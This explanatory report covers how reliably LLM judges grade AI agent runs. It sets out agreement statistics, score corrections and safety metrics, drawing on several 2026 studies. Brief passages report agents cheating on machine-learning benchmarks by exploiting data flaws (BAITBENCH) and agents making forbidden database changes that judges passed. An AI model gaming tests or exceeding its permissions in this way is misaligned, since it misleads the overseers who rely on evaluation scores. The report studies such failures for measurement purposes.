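Suppose people label 200 runs, and the judge agrees with them on 180, or 90%:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say success | 176 | 4 | 180 |
| People say failure | 16 | 4 | 20 |

The judge's sensitivity is 176/180, or 98%, but its specificity is 4/20, or 20%. It misses four out of five failures, and its agreement with the human labels is high because there are many more successes than failures.

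*Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here people pass 90% of the runs, the judge passes 96%, and their verdicts agree on 90%. If the verdicts were unrelated, they would be expected to agree on 0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.04, or 86.8%, of the runs. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868), or about 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A judge that passed every run would also agree with people on 90% of the runs, but its kappa would be 0.

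With 20 failures, the measured specificity of 20% has a 95% interval of 8% to 42%. With 100 failures and the same measured specificity, the interval would be 13% to 29%.

Without the record from step 1, the tester could badly overestimate the judge's specificity. Suppose the tester labels all eight runs that the judge failed but only a quarter of the 192 it passed. This sample would contain four failures that the judge caught and about four that it missed, so the judge's specificity would appear to be 50%. Giving each labeled run from the passed group a weight of four corrects the estimate to 20%.

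### Four ways to grade 2,160 runs

In a study published in November 2026, Im compared four ways of grading the same τ²-bench runs. Two agents, one built on GPT-4.1 and one on the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, attempted 50 airline tasks and 40 shop tasks. Each agent attempted each task three times in each of four setups, which produced 2,160 runs, or "episodes". In three of the setups, another model checked database changes before they went through.

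The first method was the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database and the agent's actions with an answer key. The second was a judge, GPT-4.1 mini, that read the conversation and tool calls but had neither the policy nor the answer key. The third was the same judge with the policy added. The fourth was a simple rule that checked whether the agent had changed the database when it should have and left it alone otherwise.

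The judge without the policy graded every run twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. A high match rate was to be expected, because the judge passed about 95% of runs, and two unrelated sets of verdicts with that pass rate would match about 90% of the time. The judge agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of runs, barely more than the 53.4% it would have reached by passing everything. Of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed, the judge passed 929.

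To find out which method was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the runs. For each run, they judged whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. Im weighted the results to represent all 2,160 runs.

In 11 of the 120 runs, the agent made a forbidden change to the database. The main judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. It had seen shortened transcripts, so Im repeated the test with full ones and added two stronger judges. The table gives those results, with sensitivity and specificity calculated by dividing Im's error rates on the first question by the share of runs that people labelled as successes or failures.

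| Grading method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 98% | 11% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 100% | 11% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 23% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77% | 70% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 26% | 100% | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 97% | 50% | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 80% | 84% | 0 | 9 |

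The simple rule caught all 11 runs with forbidden changes because of how Im defined them. A run counted if people judged the change wrong and the answer key called for no change. The rule checks for unexpected changes against the same answer key, so it could not have missed any. A fairer test uses all 53 runs in which people thought the agent made the wrong decision about the database. The rule caught 24 of these, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, and the benchmark's scoring caught 40. Most of the rule's misses were changes that the agent was right to make but made with the wrong details or at the wrong time.

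Im suggests that a company without an answer key could specify in advance which types of request should lead to a change. That would be hard for an airline, because some cancellations are allowed and others aren't, depending on the fare and the booking date. The rule would have to look up each reservation, as the guards in *Near-Miss* do.

Adding the policy made GPT-5.6 Sol catch all 11 forbidden changes, but it also marked as failures 40 of the 55 runs that people considered correct on all three questions. The judge may have failed some of these runs for mistakes the agent later corrected, which the labellers had agreed to ignore if the final state followed the policy. Giving the judge a rubric that states the same standard could show how many.

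The study used judges from one company with one basic prompt, and it included only 11 forbidden changes. But Im also cites Advani's study of 9,876 runs on the same benchmark, in which judges scored at most 0.65 at distinguishing successes from failures, where 0.5 is chance.

### Phones, web pages and a coffee shop

Judges have done much better on phone tasks. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested six judging methods, each with five models, on 931 runs by agents operating Android apps. Two to four people labelled each run. The judges misclassified 9% to 24% of the runs, depending on the method and model. People labelled 47% of the runs as failures, so a judge could not have scored well by passing every run.

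The most accurate combination was also one of the simplest. Gemini 3 Flash was given the task, the agent's actions and 48 screenshots spread over the run, and was right 90.9% of the time. More elaborate methods that broke the task into parts or asked several structured questions were not consistently better. With GPT-5-mini, one of them used six times as many tokens as the simple method and was about as accurate.

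An earlier study, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù and colleagues, 2025), compared 12 judges with expert labels on 1,302 runs by web agents. According to Im, the study found that the benchmarks' own rule-based checks undercounted successes. No judge was best on every benchmark. The experts also labelled side effects and needless repetition, but the tasks had no written policy for the agent to break.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided 305 desktop computer tasks into 2,814 smaller goals. At each step of a run, people recorded which goal the agent was pursuing, whether that goal was feasible, whether the step advanced it, and whether the step completed it. Two people labelling independently agreed with kappas of 0.85 to 0.99 on these four questions, so the questions were clear enough for human answers to serve as a standard.

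The judge did almost as well as a second person on some of these questions and much worse on others. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly judged whether the agent had completed a goal in 94.1% of cases, compared with 95.6% for a second person. On whether a goal was feasible, the judge scored 61.9 out of 100 and the second person scored 91.6, on a measure that weights feasible and infeasible cases equally. The judge labeled goals infeasible in 5.1% of cases, while people did so in 15.3%. A developer could therefore use the judge to measure how much of a task an agent had finished, but it would often miss that a goal was infeasible.

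The worst result comes from the automatic quality check on an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, compared the check with a thorough human review. In one batch of conversations, the reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which the check had caught two (22%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 55%). In a larger batch, the check caught none of 23 defects.

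However, these figures don't measure what the judge noticed, because the check ignored its scores. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and the check failed none of those 125. Some of the notes may have been false alarms, so they don't show that the judge was accurate, but they do show that the company needed to connect the judge to its quality check before looking for a better judge.

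### Evidence, rubrics and kinds of failure

These studies used different judges, tasks and measures, so comparing them can't show exactly why the results vary so much. But some of the studies changed one factor at a time, and their results suggest three causes.

A judge's accuracy depends partly on the evidence it is given. In the phone study, providing 48 screenshots instead of only the final one raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points. Im found that missing evidence could also cause false alarms. The model that checked changes before they went through received only the first 800 characters of each tool result. In one run, an order's status began at character 950, and the checker rejected a legitimate change five times. From the second rejection on, it gave the reason that the conversation did not confirm the order's status.

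*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents cheat on machine-learning tasks. An agent could raise its score on a public test by exploiting a flaw in the data, but the trick would fail on hidden data. The judges saw both scores, which is unusually strong evidence. Two judges from different companies agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.87. Their kappa fell to 0.52 on a task with nothing to learn, where they had to decide whether the agent had only looked at the answers or had built them into its solution. These kappas compare one judge with another, so a mistake that both judges made would count as agreement.

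A judge can also misclassify problems when its rubric has no category for them. The coffee company's judge could score only whether the agent understood the customer, used the brand's tone and personalised the service. Of the judge's 125 notes, 114 described problems with the cart or with the customer's confirmation of the order. The rubric had no category for these, and the judge filed 113 of them under tone. People eventually found 30 recurring problems, half of them in areas the rubric did not cover.

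Some failures are easier to see than others. If a phone agent was supposed to set an alarm, the final screen shows whether it did. But a forbidden cancellation looks like good service unless the judge compares the policy with the booking details. Zhang and colleagues found that their company's automatic system worked best on problems visible in a single message, such as a reply in the wrong language, and worst on those that depended on several messages. In one conversation, a customer with dairy in the cart mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A judge that considers only the agent's last reply can't tell that the agent needed to ask another question about the order. It therefore makes sense to report a judge's specificity separately for each serious kind of failure.

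### When people disagree

Im and the second labeller agreed on whether the agent had handled the request correctly in 84% of runs, but on whether it had followed the policy in only 65%. They then relabelled compliance, judging it by the final state alone. Agreement rose to 74%, but kappa fell from 0.32 to 0.31 because both labellers now called more runs compliant, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 49% to 63%. Reporting only one of these two measures would have misled readers about whether the new rule helped.

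None of the four grading methods matched the final policy labels better than a rule that called every run compliant. The labels were so uncertain that this may be due to the question as much as the judges, so Im draws no conclusion about which method is best on policy. For the other two questions, Im repeated the analysis using only labels that both people had agreed on from the start, and the main results held.

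Research proposals are even harder to grade. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. When they scored independently, they agreed on only 53% of pairs, about what chance would produce.

The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Where they were strongly confident, their agreement with researchers outside the discussion rose from 59% to 68%. Agreement across all scores fell from 53% to 49%, so discussion alone did not help. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with these labels 77% of the time.

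Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can correct such mistakes. In another 23%, they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighted importance, novelty and practicality differently. A majority vote would produce a label in those cases, but it would not show that either person was wrong.

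The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Almost every other model was close to chance. These scores are best compared with the 77% that researchers reached, since nobody can expect a judge to match labels on which experts differ. The comparison covers only pairs with a confident label and a large gap in scores, so it doesn't show how models would do on less clear-cut pairs.

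The tester can keep the contested cases from an agent's runs and report them separately. If two people still disagree about a refund after rereading the policy, the company should probably clarify the policy. Until it does, the judge should send such cases to a person.

### Whether agreement is enough

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) argues that the whole chain of agent evaluation is less trustworthy than its scores suggest. Of the 55 papers Caban examined, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Caban chose the papers to illustrate the main problems, so the share may differ in the field as a whole. Other papers in the set used the wrong measure. Cohen's kappa requires the same two raters for every item, so a changing panel of judges needs a related measure, such as Krippendorff's alpha.

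Caban argues more broadly that weaknesses in a test multiply. If faulty tasks reduce a test's validity by 30%, an unrealistic simulated customer by 20% and a poor judge by 25%, the test keeps 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%, of its validity. Caban calls this a heuristic, and it is hard to use as anything more because nobody can measure what percentage of its validity a test has left. The multiplication also assumes that the faults are independent. If the judge's mistakes fall mostly on tasks that were already broken, fixing the tasks would remove much of both problems.

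People and judges can agree about a run that was a poor test. Caban cites an experiment in which the same agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. If a simulated customer is unusually polite and clear, two people and a judge may all correctly pass the run, but an agent that can't handle real customers will still look good. Kappa can be high despite this problem, so a tester would have to compare the runs with real conversations to detect it.

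Caban also proposes minimum agreement of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scores and 0.80 for decisions such as whether to deploy an agent. Even Im's two labellers reached only 0.69 on their clearest question before they resolved their disagreements. A fixed minimum is also flawed because, as Im's policy labels showed, kappa depends on how common failures are as well as on how careful the raters are. For a deployment decision, an airline would learn more from the judge's specificity on unauthorised changes than from kappa.

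Human labels can be wrong too. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. Im found that the software preparing runs for the labellers had been cutting off long tool results, and fixed it before labelling began. Otherwise, two careful labellers could have agreed on the wrong label because neither saw the evidence.

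Mistakes in the labels can make a judge look worse or better than it is. If the judge and the labels are each right 95% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on only 90.5% of runs. But if a confident closing message misleads both the judge and the labellers, their shared mistake counts as agreement.

Human labels can be wrong, which is a reason to check them as well as the judge. After the first comparison, a third person can re-examine the runs on which the judge and the labels differ, without knowing which verdict is the judge's. They should also re-examine a random sample of the runs on which the two agree. If they review only the disagreements, any correction moves the labels towards the judge, so its measured accuracy rises even if the mistakes it shares with the labels remain undetected.

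## Correcting scores for the judge's mistakes

A tester who knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can use them to estimate the true success rate from the pass rate the judge reports. Rogan and Gladen published this method in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

### From the observed rate to the true rate

A judge passes most of the successful runs and wrongly passes some of the failed ones. If the true success rate is θ, then:

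observed pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*:

estimated success rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 passes 80% of an agent's runs. The corrected estimate of the agent's success rate is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.65, or about 77%. The judge wrongly passed about 7% of all the runs and wrongly failed about 4%, so the 80% pass rate was about 3 percentage points too high.

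The same judge would give a perfect agent 95% and an agent that always fails 30%. It scores agents too high if their true success rate is below about 86% and too low if it is higher. It also shrinks the differences between them, so a true lead of 10 points shows up as 6.5 points.

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The formula divides any error in the observed rate by J. If sensitivity and specificity sum to 1.2, J is 0.2, so an observed rate that is 2 points off puts the estimate 10 points off. For the main judge in Im's study, J was 0.09, so errors would grow about elevenfold.

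The formula is no use if the judge passes every run, because an observed pass rate of 100% gives an estimate of 100% or more, whatever the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Zhang and colleagues point out such a case at the coffee company, whose automatic check passed every conversation in one batch.

### An interval that includes the labelled sample

The sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an interval that accounts for this. If the judge passes a share p of n runs, and people have labelled m₁ successes and m₀ failures, the variance of the estimate is approximately:

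[p(1 − p)/n + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀] / J²

In the example, suppose the 80% comes from 1,000 runs, and the labelled sample has 100 successes and 100 failures. The corrected score's standard error is 3.6 points, so its 95% interval runs from about 70% to 84%. A tester who ignored the judge's mistakes would report 77.5% to 82.5%. Judging an unlimited number of runs would only reduce the corrected score's margin of error from about 7 points to 6.

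For small samples, Lee and colleagues add one correct and one incorrect verdict to each labelled group. Otherwise, a judge that made no mistakes on ten labelled failures would appear to have a specificity of 100%. In their simulations, the corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the judge's raw score almost never did, except near the success rate where the judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out.

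With several runs per task, the tester should instead use a bootstrap over tasks, applied separately to the labelled and unlabelled sets.

### Dividing labels between successes and failures

Lee and colleagues also work out how to split a fixed number of labels to get the narrowest interval. If the judge is fairly accurate, the best ratio is roughly:

m₀ / m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity))

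In the example this is 0.25 × √6, or about 0.61, so 200 labels should cover about 76 failures and 124 successes. The formula requires the judge's error rates, which Lee and colleagues estimate from a pilot of about ten successes and ten failures.

Here the rule narrows the interval only slightly compared with an equal split, from ±7.1 to ±7.0 points. The gain is larger for an agent that nearly always succeeds. With a true success rate of 95% and a specificity of 0.90, the rule gives about 25 failures and 175 successes. If the number of judged runs is unlimited, the interval is 23% narrower than with an equal split.

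However, nobody knows which runs failed until someone labels them, so finding 25 failures among random runs of that agent would take about 500 labels. A random sample of 200 would contain about ten failures, and its interval would be just as narrow by the same variance formula. A random sample is therefore usually good enough for estimating the success rate. Checking whether the judge detects forbidden cancellations would also require many more failures than either method supplies.

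### When the judge ranks the worse agent first

Suppose agent A succeeds on 70% of runs and agent B on 66%. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 for both. Its specificity is 0.7 for A but only 0.5 for B, because B's failures look polished.

- A's score is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.3 = 75.5%.
- B's score is 0.66 × 0.95 + 0.34 × 0.5 = 79.7%.

B appears to lead by about 4 points but is really 4 points behind. Correcting each score with that agent's own specificity gives the true rates. But if the tester labels only A's runs and uses A's specificity for both agents, B's corrected score is 76.5% and its false lead grows to 6.5 points.

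*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which correction made a comparison less accurate. The models answered multiple-choice biology questions, and the judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw scores put Qwen 12.7 points ahead. Correcting both scores with error rates measured on Qwen's answers put Qwen 33 points ahead, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49.

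The shared correction failed because J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false lead, but the resulting interval ran from a 64-point lead for Qwen to a 53-point lead for Gemma. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, along with the difference in J and its interval. Shared error rates can still mislead when that interval includes zero. It did on maths questions, where the shared correction gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points although the two models were practically equal.

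Fiedler's models only answered questions, but Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found the same problem with agents. Three judges graded code changes from 35 coding agents on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The judges were more likely to pass a change that failed the benchmark's tests if it came from a stronger agent. On the same tasks, their false-pass rate was 21 to 26 points higher for the better half of the agents than for the worse half. Li found the same pattern with eight agents built on a different scaffold.

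Some of those false passes may come from mistakes in the tests. Another model, given the official fix, disagreed with the test result for 23% of a sample of changes that failed the tests but that most of the judges had passed. But this rate was about the same for strong and weak agents, so test errors probably don't explain the pattern.

Judges may simply give higher scores to a stronger model's work, whether it is right or wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) compared 19 scoring models on maths answers. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of them passed wrong answers from a large Llama model more often than wrong answers from a small one. Setting a separate pass mark for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, removed the difference.

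A company that updates its agent may want to reuse the labels from the old version. Li tested this on 20 pairs of successive versions with three judges. Correcting the new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version made the comparison worse in 59 of 60 cases, and the average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of that increase comes from dividing by a small J. In simulations where the judge treated both versions alike, the correction multiplied the error by 1.7 on average, compared with 5.2 in the real data.

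Li also found a clear reversal on τ-bench's shop tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o by 9 points when runs were scored by the final database, but GPT-4o led by 18 when GPT-6 Sol was the judge. Claude broke the rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message in every conversation, while GPT-4o broke it much less often. This rule appeared in about a third of the judge's explanations for failing Claude's successful runs. The judge was applying a stricter standard than the benchmark, so the company would have to decide whether breaking that rule counts as a failure before correcting the scores.

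### What judge errors do to pass@k and pass^k

A judge's small error rates matter more when a tester combines several runs. If the judge's mistakes are independent, a perfect agent run five times and graded with a sensitivity of 0.95 has a measured pass^5 of 0.95⁵, or 77%. An agent that always fails, graded with a specificity of 0.9, has a measured pass@5 of 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

The effect is smaller if the judge makes the same mistake on every run of a task. It would then fail the perfect agent on the same 5% of tasks every time, so pass^5 would be 95%, and pass the hopeless agent on the same 10% every time, so pass@5 would be 10%.

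Real judges are probably somewhere in between. In data on web agents that Li reanalysed, the judges' errors on two different agents' attempts at the same task had a typical correlation of 0.22. Two attempts by the same agent are more alike, so the judges' errors on them may be more correlated. The middle row of the table assumes a correlation of 0.22 and a judge error rate that follows a beta distribution across tasks.

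| Judge's mistakes on the same task | pass^5 of a perfect agent | pass@5 of an agent that always fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 77% | 41% |
| Correlation of 0.22 | 84% | 30% |
| Always repeated | 95% | 10% |

Independent mistakes make a steady agent look erratic. The perfect agent would score about 0.81 for outcome consistency instead of 1, even with a very large number of runs. Repeated mistakes leave its consistency at 1 but make some tasks look impossible for it.

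Judges on a panel can also make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine judges on a panel were wrong about 51 of 1,000 items. If their mistakes had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel was equivalent to about two independent judges.

If the mistakes are independent, a tester can correct pass^k by replacing each pass with specificity / J and each fail with (specificity − 1) / J. The tester multiplies these numbers within each group of *k* runs, then averages the products over all groups and tasks. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.9, a pass counts as 1.06 and a fail as −0.12, and the perfect agent's corrected pass^5 is 100% on average.

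This correction goes wrong if the judge repeats its mistakes on the same task, or if the judge is less accurate on some tasks than others and the tester uses one average error rate for all of them. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that judges' error rates varied with task difficulty, and that forecasts for repeated attempts were biased until the researchers calculated them task by task.

### Prediction-powered inference

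*Prediction-powered inference* also combines many judge verdicts with a few human labels, but it doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. The tester measures how far off the judge's pass rate is on a labelled random sample and adjusts the overall score by that amount:

estimate = judge's pass rate on unlabelled runs + (human pass rate − judge's pass rate on labelled runs)

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 1,000 unlabelled runs. On another 200 runs, people pass 75% and the judge passes 79%. The corrected estimate of the pass rate is 80% + (75% − 79%), or 76%.

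A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less influence if it is less accurate:

estimate = human pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on unlabelled runs − judge's pass rate on labelled runs)

With λ = 1 this is the ordinary version, and with λ = 0 it does not use the judge's scores. The tester chooses λ to minimize the variance. Here the best value is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 75.6%.

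*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives variance formulas for each method. The table applies them to an example with 1,000 unlabelled runs, 200 labelled runs, an agent with a true success rate of 77%, and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.8 points |
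| Rogan–Gladen | ±7.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.6 points |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than the human labels alone, even though it uses six times as many runs. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, it always has a higher variance than prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect. In their simulations of a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, its intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. On votes from Chatbot Arena, with 40 to 50 labels for each pair of models, the 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen.

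Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it still works when the labelled runs have a different success rate from the runs being scored, for example because a tester added extra failures to the labelled sample. Prediction-powered inference would then be biased unless the tester weighted the runs to correct for this.

But Rogan–Gladen needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both sets, and the results from Fiedler and Li suggest that they often aren't when the agent changes. PPI++ with fresh labels for each agent is the safer default, though it can still be badly wrong with a very poor judge. In Fiedler's biology test, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7, when the true lead was 4.8.

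Prediction-powered inference can also estimate pass^5 without assuming anything about whether the judge's mistakes recur. The tester treats each task as one item, which passes if all five runs succeed. The judge labels every task and people label a random sample of them, but people may have to label five runs to get one data point.

### When to label more runs by hand

Lee and colleagues calculated when the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a better estimate than using the same number of human labels on their own, assuming unlimited judge verdicts. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even for an agent that succeeds half the time. A judge with 90% on both helps only if the agent's success rate is between 17% and 83%. For an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, the judge needs about 96% on both. So the correction is least useful for the agents a company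 is most likely to deploy. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another test of chatbot answers.

PPI++ rarely does worse than human labels alone, but it may not do much better. Li cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that even with unlimited verdicts, a judge can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. For the judge in the table, that factor is 1.9. For a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, it would be only 1.03, so the tester would gain almost nothing by using the judge.

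The gain is smaller still when comparing two versions of an agent. Both versions mostly succeed on the same tasks, so only the tasks where their results differ are informative, and Li found that the judges were less accurate on those. With 80 labelled coding tasks, PPI++ only narrowed the average interval for the difference from 14.9 to 14.2 points.

In Li's planning example, two versions differ by 5 points overall on 300 tasks and have different results on a quarter of them. Detecting the difference requires human labels for both versions on 217 tasks without a judge and 202 with one. The judge saves 30 labels but has to grade 600 runs, so using it is worthwhile only if a human label costs more than 20 times as much as a judge verdict. Li also found that the intervals were too narrow with 20 labelled tasks, and suggests 40 as a rough minimum.

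On a small benchmark, the tester can skip the correction by having people label every run. For example, five runs of each of the 26 clean airline tasks make 130 runs, fewer than the 200 labels in the examples above.

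## Deciding whether an agent is reliable enough

A company deciding whether to use an agent has to consider how serious each failure would be as well as how often the agent fails. An airline might accept an agent that wrongly refuses one valid refund in 20, because staff can correct the mistake later, but reject one that pays a large refund to the wrong person once in 1,000 conversations. It therefore makes sense to look at the severity of failures before the success rate or any overall score.

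### Scoring violations and harm

Rabanser and colleagues measure severity in two parts. *Compliance* is the share of runs in which the agent breaks none of a set of rules. A violation counts even if it does no damage, such as when the agent skips an identity check but the caller turns out to be the account holder.

Each run with a violation gets a weight for its worst error: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1.0 for high. The *harm score* is 1 minus the average of these weights, so a higher score means less harm. The safety score combines the two parts:

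safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

Suppose one agent commits a violation of the most severe grade in 1% of its runs, and another commits one of the least severe grade in 4%. Both score 0.99, the first from 1 − 0.01 × 1.0 and the second from 1 − 0.04 × 0.25. Under this formula, one of the most severe violations counts as much as four of the least severe. That is hard to accept if the most severe grade means a deleted customer database and the least severe means a $5 overpayment. An airline could replace the weights with estimated costs in dollars, but it should still report the number of most severe violations separately.

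A judge model, GPT-4o, graded each error from 0 to 10. Its instructions described scores of 6 to 8 as "high" and gave exposed personal data as an example. But the researchers counted that range as medium when they converted the scores to weights. Revealing another customer's details would therefore usually get a weight of 0.5, and only errors that the instructions called "critical", such as data loss, would get 1.0.

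### Wrong charges and refunds

On τ-bench's airline tasks, the judge model checked for unauthorised changes, wrong charges or refunds, skipped identity checks, and cases where a customer talked the agent out of following the policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and severe violations were rare.

These results depend on how well GPT-4o recognises violations. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, objected that the study did not establish how reliably the judge assessed harm. A tester checking for wrong amounts can avoid this problem by having a program compare each payment with the correct figure.

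An agent with a high safety score can also commit serious violations. Princeton University's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists one agent with a safety score of 1.00, rounded up from about 0.996, that broke a rule in about 1% of runs. Another agent has a safety score of 0.98 but a harm score of only 0.25. If these figures cover the usual 130 runs, it broke a rule in four, and two of those violations must have been of the worst grade. That puts its rate of worst-grade violations at 1.5%, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 5.5%.

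### What a clean record proves

An agent that commits no severe violations during a test may still commit some in use. If the true violation rate per run is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/n. A tester who sees no violations in *n* independent runs can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*.

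For 26 tasks run five times each, the limit is 3/130, or 2.3%, if all the runs are independent. If runs of the same task always agree, the test has only 26 independent results and the limit is about 11%. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the 130 runs are equivalent to about 43 independent ones, and the limit is about 7%. Even at the lowest limit, 2.3%, an airline with 10,000 conversations a month could have 230 severe violations in that time.

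In an essay about their study, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that an agent acting alone in high-stakes work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before its reliability stopped being a concern. The table shows how many independent runs without a failure are needed to demonstrate such rates.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 |
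| 0.001% | 300,000 |

A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so one failure in 3,000 runs leaves a possible rate of 0.16%.

The rule also assumes that the tester notices every violation. If a judge catches only half of them, the limit doubles. The main judge in Im's study passed all 11 runs that contained forbidden changes, so finding no violations with that judge would be almost no evidence that an agent had made none.

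A tester can learn more from a limited number of runs by concentrating on requests where a severe failure is possible. Suppose only 5% of customers ask for refunds that the policy forbids. If the agent refuses correctly in 300 independent tests of such requests, its failure rate on them is below about 1%, so these failures occur in less than about 0.05% of all conversations. The tester has to know how common the requests are to calculate this overall rate, and it doesn't cover severe failures that arise in other ways.

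Software limits can be more effective than further tests. If the refund tool rejects any payment above the ticket price, the airline doesn't need thousands of runs to measure how often the agent attempts one.

### The overall reliability score

The Princeton group's overall score is a plain average:

reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

Predictability here is the inverted Brier score. The overall reliability score excludes safety because averaging it in could obscure rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues treat any decline in safety as a separate constraint, but the safety score is also an average, so it can obscure rare disasters too.

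An agent can get a respectable overall reliability score while doing its job badly. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives that model an overall reliability of 0.70 on the clean airline tasks, though it succeeded in 20.5% of runs and broke a rule in 64%. Its robustness was 0.98, probably because the few tasks it could do were easy enough that it could still do them when the wording or format changed.

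The equal weights are also a choice. The PREreview reviewer pointed out that a bank would care much more about harm than about steady costs, while a research assistant's users might not, and asked for guidance on choosing weights. The reviewer also asked whether the score counts related qualities twice. Across the 15 agents on Princeton's tracker, predictability correlates modestly with consistency (about 0.4) and robustness (about 0.3), but much more strongly with accuracy (about 0.93).

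### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

The study's main claim is that agents have become much more accurate in two years but only slightly more reliable. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the gap between gains in accuracy and reliability could help explain why agents have had only gradual economic effects, but they did not test this.

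The tracker's figures seem to support the claim. The lowest-ranked agent has an accuracy of 16.7% and an overall reliability of 0.69, while the highest-ranked agent has 74.6% and 0.87. Accuracy differs by about 58 percentage points, but reliability differs by only 0.18.

But the accuracy and reliability scales aren't comparable, because even a poor agent scores high on reliability. The top agent's shortfall from a perfect score is 70% smaller than the bottom agent's in accuracy and 58% smaller in reliability. Measured this way, reliability still lags, but by much less. Some parts of the reliability score also have little room to rise. Twelve of the 15 agents already score 0.95 or more for coping with tool faults.

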